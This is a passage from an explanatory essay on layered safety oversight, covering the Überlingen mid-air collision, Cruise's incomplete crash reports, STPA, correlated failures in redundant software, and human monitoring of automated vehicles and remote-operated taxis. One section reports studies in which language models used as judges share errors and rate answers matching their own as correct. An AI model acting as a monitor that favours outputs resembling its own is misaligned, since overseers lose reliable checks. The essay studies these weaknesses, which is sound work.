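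BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators, reconstructs the last two minutes:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alarm alerts controllers in Karlsruhe, who then try to phone Zurich but cannot get through |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| About 35 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
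| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend again |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear |

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. When a copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

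The controller believed he had solved the problem, because in his process model the Tupolev was descending out of the way of a Boeing that was flying level. TCAS did not automatically inform controllers of its commands, and the radar did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. By then he was at another screen, dealing with a delayed Airbus. TCAS could reverse its commands if a crew disobeyed, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction, and these two were descending almost level with each other.

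The rules did not make clear whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. ICAO (2002), the UN's civil aviation agency, pointed to its 1997 training guidance, under which pilots should follow TCAS. But ICAO's operating procedures also let pilots use their best judgement. The Tupolev's manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, yet elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. FlightGlobal reports that Russian procedures at the time gave priority to the controller, while European ones gave priority to TCAS.

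In November 2003 ICAO amended its procedures, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004). Pilots must now follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the TCAS command.

The rule gives a machine's command priority over a person's because, in those last seconds, TCAS has fresher information than the controller and can coordinate both aircraft. People still have some control, since they chose this priority in advance, when they had time to think about it. BFU argues that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply, since each aircraft's escape depends on what the other does.

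However, crews do not always follow a clear rule. In 2011 two aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. One crew had begun to follow TCAS and then followed the controller instead, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum. BFU also recommended that ICAO develop a way to send TCAS commands to controllers automatically. This would give controllers feedback that a rule about which instruction to follow does not provide.

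The layers above the controller also contributed to the accident. Technicians were working on the radar system, which had disabled the visual collision alarm without the controller's knowledge. The main phone lines were off and the backup system was faulty. A second controller was resting, as night staff had done for years with management's knowledge, and this practice is the sort of drift that Rasmussen describes. BFU calculates that the controller needed to order the descent 103 seconds before the collision to keep the aircraft properly separated. The alarm in Karlsruhe came 25 seconds before that deadline, so a working phone line might have allowed Karlsruhe to warn him in time.

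### Cruise: the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to NHTSA within a day and update the report on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the matter in September 2024, records that neither report mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed the earlier reports.

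Yet Cruise had sent NHTSA a video of the whole incident on 3 October, before it filed the first report. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) quotes the agency as saying it discovered the omission by viewing video it had requested. The regulator therefore had the crucial fact on video before it had an accurate written account, but the recording did not update anyone's process model until somebody watched it and compared it with the report.

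Authority over Cruise was divided between NHTSA, which could penalise the company for its reports, and California, which could take its cars off the road. ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's licence, and that the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and later recalled all 950 cars for a software update. Regulators cannot use such powers well if the account they receive omits the most dangerous part of the incident.

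Under the settlement, Cruise paid $1.5 million and had to produce a plan for reporting crashes more objectively. For at least two years, it also had to report every 90 days on its software updates, known traffic violations, the extent of its operations and the measures it used to judge safety. Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and found that four others, about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, needed more detail.

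These duties gave NHTSA more information to check, but most of it still came from the company under scrutiny. The school district in Austin had an advantage because its own cameras recorded what the taxis did.

### Cost and evidence

Models of this kind take a lot of work. The taxi fleet described earlier had 13 subsystems. If each could give only three commands, and analysts asked the four STPA questions about every command, they would have 156 cases to examine before they looked for causes. Rasmussen's approach is also demanding, since he thinks researchers must study each type of hazard separately and understand the work at every level.

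Thomas (2024) says in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that analysts also need practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), the aims of a more formal method include helping newcomers who get stuck and finding gaps in an analysis. The method is a useful improvement, but its aims also suggest that results have depended a good deal on who did the analysis.

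Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA is cheaper than older methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to combinations of failures, and failure modes and effects analysis, which traces the effects of each part's failure. They say that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, often involving software. In some cases, analysts examined a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause.

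If this holds generally, it is a strong argument for the method. But Leveson developed STPA and Thomas teaches it, and in their summary they give no figures and refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops. Comparisons by people with no stake in the result would be stronger evidence. Finding more scenarios also doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents, because some scenarios may be too unlikely to matter, and engineers have limited time to deal with them. Berger (2023), in *STPA Guide*, offers optional extensions that focus the analysis, with an autonomous work machine as the example.

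Older methods are also hard to validate, even though they often produce a precise probability. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. STPA makes no such prediction, so it is harder to refute from experience, but it can at least include bad software requirements and human misunderstandings, for which nobody has a reliable failure rate.

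A control diagram can also be wrong about the organisation it describes. One based on Zurich's duty roster would have shown two controllers at work on the night of the collision, but a visitor to the control room on a quiet night would have seen only one working.

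## Do more layers of oversight make a system safer?

Adding a layer of oversight usually makes a system safer, but often by much less than the layer's own success rate suggests, because layers can fail together. On the night of the Überlingen collision, for example, the Zurich control centre had no visual alarm, phone lines or second controller.

### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice stops most dangers but has holes that open, close and move as conditions change. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes two kinds of hole. Active failures are errors or rule violations by front-line staff, such as the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin. Latent failures come from management decisions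 or flawed design, and can go unnoticed for a long time.

Suppose a system has three layers, each of which misses 1 dangerous event in 100. If the layers are independent, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others will miss the same event, so the chance that all three miss it is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have a common cause that defeats all three layers together. For a taxi, this might be heavy rain that blurs the cameras used by the driving software, the runtime monitor and the remote agent. The common cause alone lets through 0.1 × 0.01 of dangerous events, or 1 in 1,000. The system therefore misses about a thousand times as many dangerous events as the first calculation implied, although no single layer is less reliable.

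In general, the chance that all *n* layers miss an event is approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

where *p* is each layer's miss rate and *β* is the share of its misses that come from the common cause. The table uses a miss rate of 1 in 100.

| Number of layers | Missed per million, no common cause | Missed per million, common cause behind 1% of misses | Missed per million, common cause behind 10% of misses |
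|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 198 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |

If a tenth of misses have a cause that affects every layer, adding a second layer helps a great deal, but adding a third hardly helps. Two layers that rarely fail together protect a system better than four that often do. Extra layers can also hide failures. Rasmussen described this problem with backup safeguards, and Analog Devices, a maker of electronic components, says it can happen with duplicated circuits.

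The formula assumes that all layers have the same miss rate, that the common cause defeats every layer, and that the remaining misses are independent. It also assumes that any one layer can stop the danger and that adding a layer does not change how well the others work. Real systems can violate each of these assumptions.

Layers can also fail together without a single event disabling them, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of all cases are hard, and each of two layers misses 1 in 10 of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each layer then misses 1 case in 100 overall. Even if their misses on hard cases are independent, both layers miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all cases, or 1 in 1,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

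### Programs that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get independent safeguards by having separate people write the same program. In N-version programming, several versions run side by side and the system uses the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those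 of an extensively tested 28th program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program failed on 2,297 cases, and another, from the other university, failed on 936. They failed together on 325 cases, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

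Some of the shared faults were natural mistakes. To find out whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot to check for 180 degrees. The omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first failed every time the second did, so it was useless as a check on the second for this fault.

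About half of the faults found involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone. Testing may also remove individual slips but leave shared misunderstandings. If so, testing each safeguard separately would make it more reliable, but its remaining errors would be more like those of the other safeguards.

The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and all of them worked on the same problem. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. Still, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson conclude that several versions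 may well be more reliable than one, but that nobody can calculate the improvement simply by multiplying failure rates.

More testing may not show whether layers fail independently in the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at extremely low failure rates, because the joint failures that matter would be too rare to observe in any practical test.

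### AI models as checkers

Language models have made it cheap to produce extra versions of a program, and according to The Shape of Code, people have begun to experiment with these versions. Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers, often by taking a majority vote among several judges.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Five freely downloadable models, each with two styles of prompt, made up a panel of ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

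*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. For this panel, the result is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. The figure measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, and does not directly predict how often the majority will be right.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

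The correlation between these stronger models and the freely downloadable ones was much lower, but a different judge helps only if it is also reasonably accurate. A mixed panel of eleven was worth 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok panel. On a second set of questions, where the stronger models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

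Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an even greater loss in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

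Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people were divided. However, the panel was also worth only about two independent judges on a different task, which was to choose the better of two answers. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared errors. A panel still has the practical advantage that its user need not know in advance which judge is best.

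A model may also be a poor check on another model that makes the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models acting as judges marked wrong answers as correct when they agreed with those answers. They therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. These results come from judging text and cannot be assumed to apply to a car's driving software and its monitor, but those two could also share errors.

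### Two people watching one machine

People can also make the same mistakes as each other, and they know when someone else is checking. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) found that teams were as likely as individuals to miss problems that an automated aid had failed to announce, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions.

In the study described in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. They followed a moving target and monitored a map and gauges, while an automated aid announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew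 member made no significant difference to either number.

The experiment does not show why pairs did no better. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to do, and there was no record of how often each person checked the instruments.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, directly measured how often people checked an automated system. Their 36 participants supervised a simulated chemical plant and could verify an automated diagnosis by opening the underlying readings. Some were solely responsible, while others believed that a partner was doing the same task and that only the team's result counted. Over 144 trials, people working alone averaged 112 full checks, compared with 85 for those who believed they had a partner.

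Pairs checked an average of 125 trials, counting any trial that at least one member checked. This was not significantly more than one person checked alone. If both members had checked as often as people working alone, and independently of each other, the pair would have covered about 137. The second person added some coverage, but the pair lost roughly half the possible gain because each member checked less.

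Psychologists call this reduction in effort "social loafing". One explanation is that people expect their own contribution to a shared task to make little difference. Another is diffusion of responsibility, the risk that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example. People may also take their colleagues' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment with 140 people in 32 brainstorming teams, in which diffusion of responsibility helped explain the effect of team size on loafing.

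In two experiments, Cymek (2018, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*) tested whether people who share a monitoring task do it better when they expect feedback on their own performance. Without that expectation, people with a partner found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. When they expected feedback, people with a partner monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better. Knowing that someone would see their individual results seems to have restored the benefit of a second person.

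Loafing may also occur when the partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected, with the defects already marked. Every defect was marked in the first three-quarters of the task, but five later ones were not. The researchers analysed results from 42 people. Those working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, compared with 3.30 for those following the robot.

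The two groups spent about the same time searching and looked at about the same area of each board. The researchers suggest that people following the robot looked without paying full attention. A manager who monitored only their search time and mouse movements would have found nothing wrong. The evidence is modest because it depends on five defects near the end of a long task, and the experiment did not directly measure attention.

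Even so, the human inspectors helped, catching about two-thirds of what the robot missed, while people working alone found only about 80% of all the defects. But robot and human together missed an average of 1.7 of the five defects, more than twice the 0.77 that people working alone missed.

### How extra safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the facilities less secure.

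Each added layer of oversight can bring its own dangers. A new guard may help stop attackers, but may also be working for them. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) discusses Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines. Extra engines make it less likely that an aircraft will lose all power, but more likely that one of them will catch fire and destroy it. The best number of engines depends on how fast the first risk falls and the second rises as engines are added.

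Sagan's other reasons are that guards may make less effort if they expect others to do the work, and that organisations may take more risks because they feel protected. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of workers who ignore a machine's first safety limit because they rely on a second one to catch any problem. Norman adds that conscientious staff may defeat a safeguard that gets in the way of their work, for instance by propping open a locked door.

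Norman also mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem. That may be true, but the crash alone does not show that fewer reviewers would have found the mistake.

The effect of loafing depends heavily on its strength. In an illustration by Sagan, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) compares this with cases in which each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently.

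| Guards | Each addition costs 15 percentage points | Each addition costs 15% of current value | Each addition costs 5% of current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's illustration, a sixth guard makes the force useless, whereas with a 5% loss the force approaches complete effectiveness. Bunn notes that there are no public data on how strong the effect is, and finds Sagan's steep decline less plausible because many facilities employ a lot of guards. More guards could also make each one more effective, since people who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away. But a company that expands quickly may overwork its existing guards or check the backgrounds of new ones less carefully.

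Ghaffarzadegan also built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument. In the simulation, adding guards could reduce security because of infiltration, and loafing made the problem worse. Overconfidence alone did not reduce security, but it made the system more vulnerable to infiltration. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, not from observations of real guards. Sagan's argument is therefore better treated as a reason to examine each proposed layer than as a general case against adding layers.

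### When an extra layer helps

An extra layer of oversight is most useful when it has information the other layers lack. If a remote agent misjudges a bus's stop arms because the picture is unclear, a second agent looking at the same picture may well make the same mistake. The bus's own camera or a signal from its driver would fail for different reasons. An organisation is also more useful as a layer when it has its own information, as the Austin school district does from its cameras.

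Using different methods also helps, but Knight and Leveson doubt that designers can rely on chance to make the methods different. Hardware engineers look for ways that parts could fail together and deliberately change their designs to avoid them. Duplicate sensors and valves in an industrial plant, like split safety requirements in a car, reduce risk only as far as engineers can prevent them from failing together, according to Primatech's *The Importance of Diversity for Redundant Safeguards*.

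Disagreement between layers can be useful even if nobody knows which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two programs on different microprocessors to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. These arrangements would miss an error that both programs made in the same way, but they don't rely on a majority vote.

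It helps to give each person a specific duty and tell them that someone will review their work. Cymek's feedback result supports this, although it comes from the laboratory. General reminders may achieve less. In Skitka's experiment, neither telling people that they must verify the automated aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" had a significant effect. Explaining the typical errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 with normal training to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of events that people missed.

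Each layer also needs enough authority to stop the danger. Suppose a taxi and a remote agent each wrongly assess 1 in 100 loading school buses as safe to pass, and their errors are independent. If the taxi may pass only when both assessments are "safe", it wrongly passes 1 bus in 10,000. If the agent can overrule the taxi, as happened in Austin, the taxi wrongly passes 1 in 100 of the buses it refers to the agent, however accurate the taxi's own assessment.

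Requiring agreement has a drawback, as in the earlier example of a taxi on a level crossing. If each of the two checks also wrongly blocks 1 safe manoeuvre in 100, the taxi will stop unnecessarily about twice as often as it would with only one check. Bunn mentions the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which requires that nobody is ever alone with one. More staff can improve safety in this case, because a small force may not have enough people to apply the rule.

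Organisations can also test how much a new layer would help. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that AI judges share. A taxi company could show its software and remote staff recorded scenes with known dangers, and count how many dangers the staff catch that the software missed. For nuclear guards, Bunn suggests collecting data from mock attacks. But the guards know when an exercise is taking place, so the exercise may not reveal the loafing that Sagan worries about.

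## Can the people at each layer do what is asked of them?

An overseer may try less hard because somebody else is also checking, but even a conscientious person will fail at a task they cannot do. Gaube and colleagues' conditions for monitoring and intervention include having the necessary information, skill and authority. Research suggests that drivers often lack the ability to supervise an automated car. There is much less evidence about remote staff, partly because taxi companies publish little about what these staff do.

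### Ability, authority and responsibility

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate a principle that Flemisch and colleagues proposed in 2012 for people who share control with machines:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to do, and should have authority to do only what they are able to do. Control belongs with whoever has enough ability and authority, and those who exert more control carry more responsibility. These comparisons are not meant literally, since nobody can measure responsibility and ability in the same units.

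Ability includes resources such as tools and time as well as skill. Giving someone the final say does not by itself put them in control, as two of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' examples show. In one, a car waits until the last second to warn its driver of danger, so the driver has full authority to steer but no time to use it. In the other, a manager has the final say on whom to hire but merely signs off on a program's recommendations.

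In *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) describe a hypothetical case in which the principle fails. Five trucks drive to a seaport in a platoon, with the rear four automatically following the leader. The leading driver leaves the motorway early to avoid possible road closures. Some of the drivers behind notice, take the wheel and reach the port on time, while the others follow the leader into a suburb and get stuck. The operations manager blames every driver who was late. The following drivers are allowed to steer away at any moment, but their responsibility exceeds their ability because they have very little warning and can see little except the back of the truck in front.

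The remote agent in Austin had enough authority to set the taxi moving. If the pictures did not show the stop arms clearly, that authority exceeded the agent's ability. The school district had more ability than authority, which the principle allows because it sets only an upper limit on authority. It would also allow a system in which nobody was responsible for anything. The principle works well for identifying people who are set up to take the blame, but a safe system also needs someone to be responsible for each important task.

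### Drivers who watch instead of drive

SAE International, an engineering standards body, numbers the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road constantly. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when the car signals them to. Both levels depend on a driver who has had little to do until they are needed.

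Drivers are slow to take over from an automated system. Calvert and colleagues report a simulator experiment with 22 professional truck drivers in a platoon. Drivers who were monitoring the system took two to three seconds on average to resume control, and those who were not took more than five. Even then, they needed more than ten seconds to become fully engaged in driving. At 80 km/h, a truck travels about 44 to 67 metres in two to three seconds and more than 220 metres in ten. The trucks in such a platoon may be only 0.6 seconds apart, about 13 metres at that speed.

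Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In another experiment that Calvert and colleagues cite, takeover times ranged from 2.8 to 23.8 seconds. A car that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little.

These experiments measure what people do when a machine asks for help. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, studied everyday use by interviewing 103 people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot or its more advanced Full Self-Driving Beta. The interviews averaged 78 minutes and covered topics such as trust, safety and typical use. The interviewers did not mention meaningful human control, but the researchers later examined the answers for signs of tracking, which they interpreted as the car meeting drivers' expectations, and of tracing.

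Tracking failed for reasons including technical limitations, bad weather and poor roads. Tracing depended on how confident drivers were, which of the two systems they used and whether they followed the safety instructions. They followed these inconsistently. Tesla had warned users of the Beta version that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Suryana and colleagues also cite earlier work on Tesla users, some of whom behaved like passengers and, in extreme cases, fell asleep at the wheel.

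The researchers recruited the interviewees mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had chosen the Beta users partly for their safety scores. The interviewees may therefore have known more about the system than most owners and driven more carefully. If even they did not always follow the instructions, a warning is probably not enough to make ordinary drivers good supervisors. But the interviews cannot show how often lapses occurred, because they rely on what people remembered and were willing to admit.

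Training is an obvious remedy, but it is unclear who should provide it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) reports a discussion among 11 Dutch driving examiners. The examiners thought that nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure drivers understood the driver-assistance functions in their cars. They did not want monitoring to become a key part of driving or driver training, because it demands extensive training and personal qualities that not everybody has.

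*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop where 11 invited experts from universities, industry and government came to similar conclusions. They generally agreed that drivers' control at Levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful. Drivers misunderstand their role, and some do not know which mode the car is in. The experts considered it unrealistic and potentially dangerous to expect a Level 3 driver to intervene when necessary. They also found that cars had too few backups for a driver who fails to respond.

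The experts proposed regular assessment of drivers, with training that changes as the software does, and continuing certification of the cars. This would deal with a weakness of the driving test, which people pass once and rely on for decades while manufacturers keep updating the cars, but it would be expensive. The workshop did not rank or test its proposals, and it opened with a presentation on why meaningful human control matters, which may have encouraged agreement. The experts' views are opinions, though they are consistent with the takeover experiments.

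### Two ways to share a steering wheel

In shared control, person and machine act together continuously. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider this a promising way to balance ability and authority, because a driver who keeps steering is less likely to lose attention. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment that compared shared control with traded control, in which person and machine take turns.

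In the shared mode, the driver and the automation could both turn the wheel at once, and the driver felt the automation's push. In the traded mode, the automation released the wheel as soon as the driver's push exceeded a low threshold. It began to take back control once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The car stayed at 50 km/h, and participants could steer but not brake. Each person drove once without automation and eight times with it, four times in each mode. On every automated drive, the system failed to detect a motorcyclist and gave no warning, so the car would have hit the motorcycle unless the driver steered away. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed with statements such as "I felt responsible for the driving task".

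The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers also reported less control when the wheel resisted them or the car steered somewhere else. They liked gentle guidance that matched what they were trying to do. The researchers recommend letting drivers intervene effortlessly and showing clearly who has authority over the car. In terms of the matching principle, a driver who has to fight the steering wheel has the authority to intervene but is less able to do so.

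These results concern the feeling of control, and a driver may feel fully responsible and still react too late. The participants knew that the automation might cause a collision, and it failed on every drive, so they were probably more alert than someone whose car has worked without fault for months. All were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. The researchers regard the experiment as preliminary evidence for their way of measuring control, not as a general finding about drivers.

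The feeling of causing an action still matters, because it may affect whether people accept responsibility. The same researchers cite earlier studies in which this feeling weakened as automation increased. People who do not feel that they caused something are less likely to accept moral responsibility for it. Automation can therefore weaken a driver's sense of responsibility even if the law and the owner's manual stay the same.

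### How many vehicles can one person oversee?

A remote agent has no steering wheel to hold and may be looking after many vehicles. Research on human–robot teams uses a simple ratio, called "fan-out", to estimate how many machines one person can handle:

number of vehicles = *N*/*I* + 1

Here *N* is the average time a vehicle can run before it needs attention, and *I* is the average time a person spends on it each time. The 1 is the vehicle the person is dealing with now.

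In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles. If we assume that each request for help takes an agent 30 seconds, each vehicle would have to run for an average of 21 minutes between requests (42 × 30 seconds) for one agent to handle all 43. The required interval may be shorter, because not every vehicle is on the road at once. If the same 70 agents served the 4,488 vehicles that Waymo had by the end of November, each agent would cover about 64, and the required interval would rise to more than half an hour.

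The ratio describes an agent who is never idle and never has two requests at once. Real requests arrive irregularly, so an agent who is busy almost all the time will build up a queue. If requests arrive at random and the time needed for each also varies randomly, the average wait is roughly

*I* × *b*/(1 − *b*)

where *b* is the share of the agent's time spent answering. With an average of 30 seconds per request, the waits for a single agent are:

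| Share of time spent answering | Average wait before the agent starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes |

Seventy agents who share one queue can be busier without causing such long waits, because each request goes to whoever is free. This works as long as the taxis need help at different times. If a power cut turned off a city's traffic lights and 700 taxis asked for help at once, each agent would have ten requests to answer. At 30 seconds each, the last taxis would wait five minutes for an answer, and some might be blocking a junction. A company therefore needs to plan its staffing for its worst hour as well as an average one.

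Outsiders cannot do this calculation for any real fleet. The companies Senator Markey questioned did not disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so *N* is unknown. The work also differs between companies. Someone who answers questions for Waymo can move quickly from one car to the next, while a Tesla employee driving a car remotely can presumably attend to only that one.

Answering requests is also very different from watching. An agent who cycled through 43 video feeds at one second each would see each taxi once every 43 seconds, and a taxi travelling at 50 km/h covers about 600 metres between looks. Nobody could prevent a collision this way, so at such ratios the taxis have to recognise when they need help.

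Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, consider a similar arrangement for robots that search burning buildings. The robot makes routine decisions itself but asks a human operator to make morally sensitive ones, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to reach a victim. The operator can also intervene without being asked. When the robot wrongly treats a sensitive decision as routine, Verhagen and colleagues count it as a hit if the operator intervenes and a miss if not. Counting these in simulations would show how well the operator compensates for the robot's failures to ask.

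A taxi company could do the same with recorded scenes. But an agent who sees only what the taxis refer can't score a hit, however able the agent is. In Austin, the taxi did refer the case, and the agent answered wrongly. A company that studied only its agents' answers would find mistakes like that one but miss the cases that taxis should have referred and did not.

How quickly agents can respond is also uncertain. An agent who receives a request has to make sense of an unfamiliar street, like a driver who has not been watching the road. The truck drivers in that position needed more than five seconds on average, so the three seconds assumed for a remote agent in the earlier stopping-distance example may be too short. The comparison is imperfect, because the truck drivers had to regain physical control and a remote agent may only need to choose an answer. Direct measurements from the companies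 would be much better evidence.

### Designers and regulators

Designers usually have time to think and know the system better than its users do, but they may not see themselves as responsible for what it does. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examines three crashes in the United States. The first was a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. In 2018, another Tesla hit a parked police car, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

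The Uber car's software detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision and determined with 1.3 seconds left that braking was necessary. It could not act because Uber had disabled emergency braking by the automated system. The company relied on the human operator to intervene but had not designed the system to alert them. The operator was distracted, did not have the information in time, and reacted less than a second before the impact.

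Calvert and colleagues conclude that none of the three cars was under meaningful human control. The drivers could be expected to know that others might hold them responsible, but research on attention suggests that people cannot monitor a car as well as these companies required. The designers knew their systems had limits, but appeared to use disclaimers to avoid responsibility for the results.

The evidence about designers is thin. It comes from manuals and public statements, which may reflect legal advice more than the engineers' beliefs. Investigators had not yet published a report on the police-car crash, so the researchers relied on media accounts of police statements. The researchers also acknowledge that attentive human drivers might not have prevented these accidents. Three serious crashes can show that a gap in control exists, but not how common it is.

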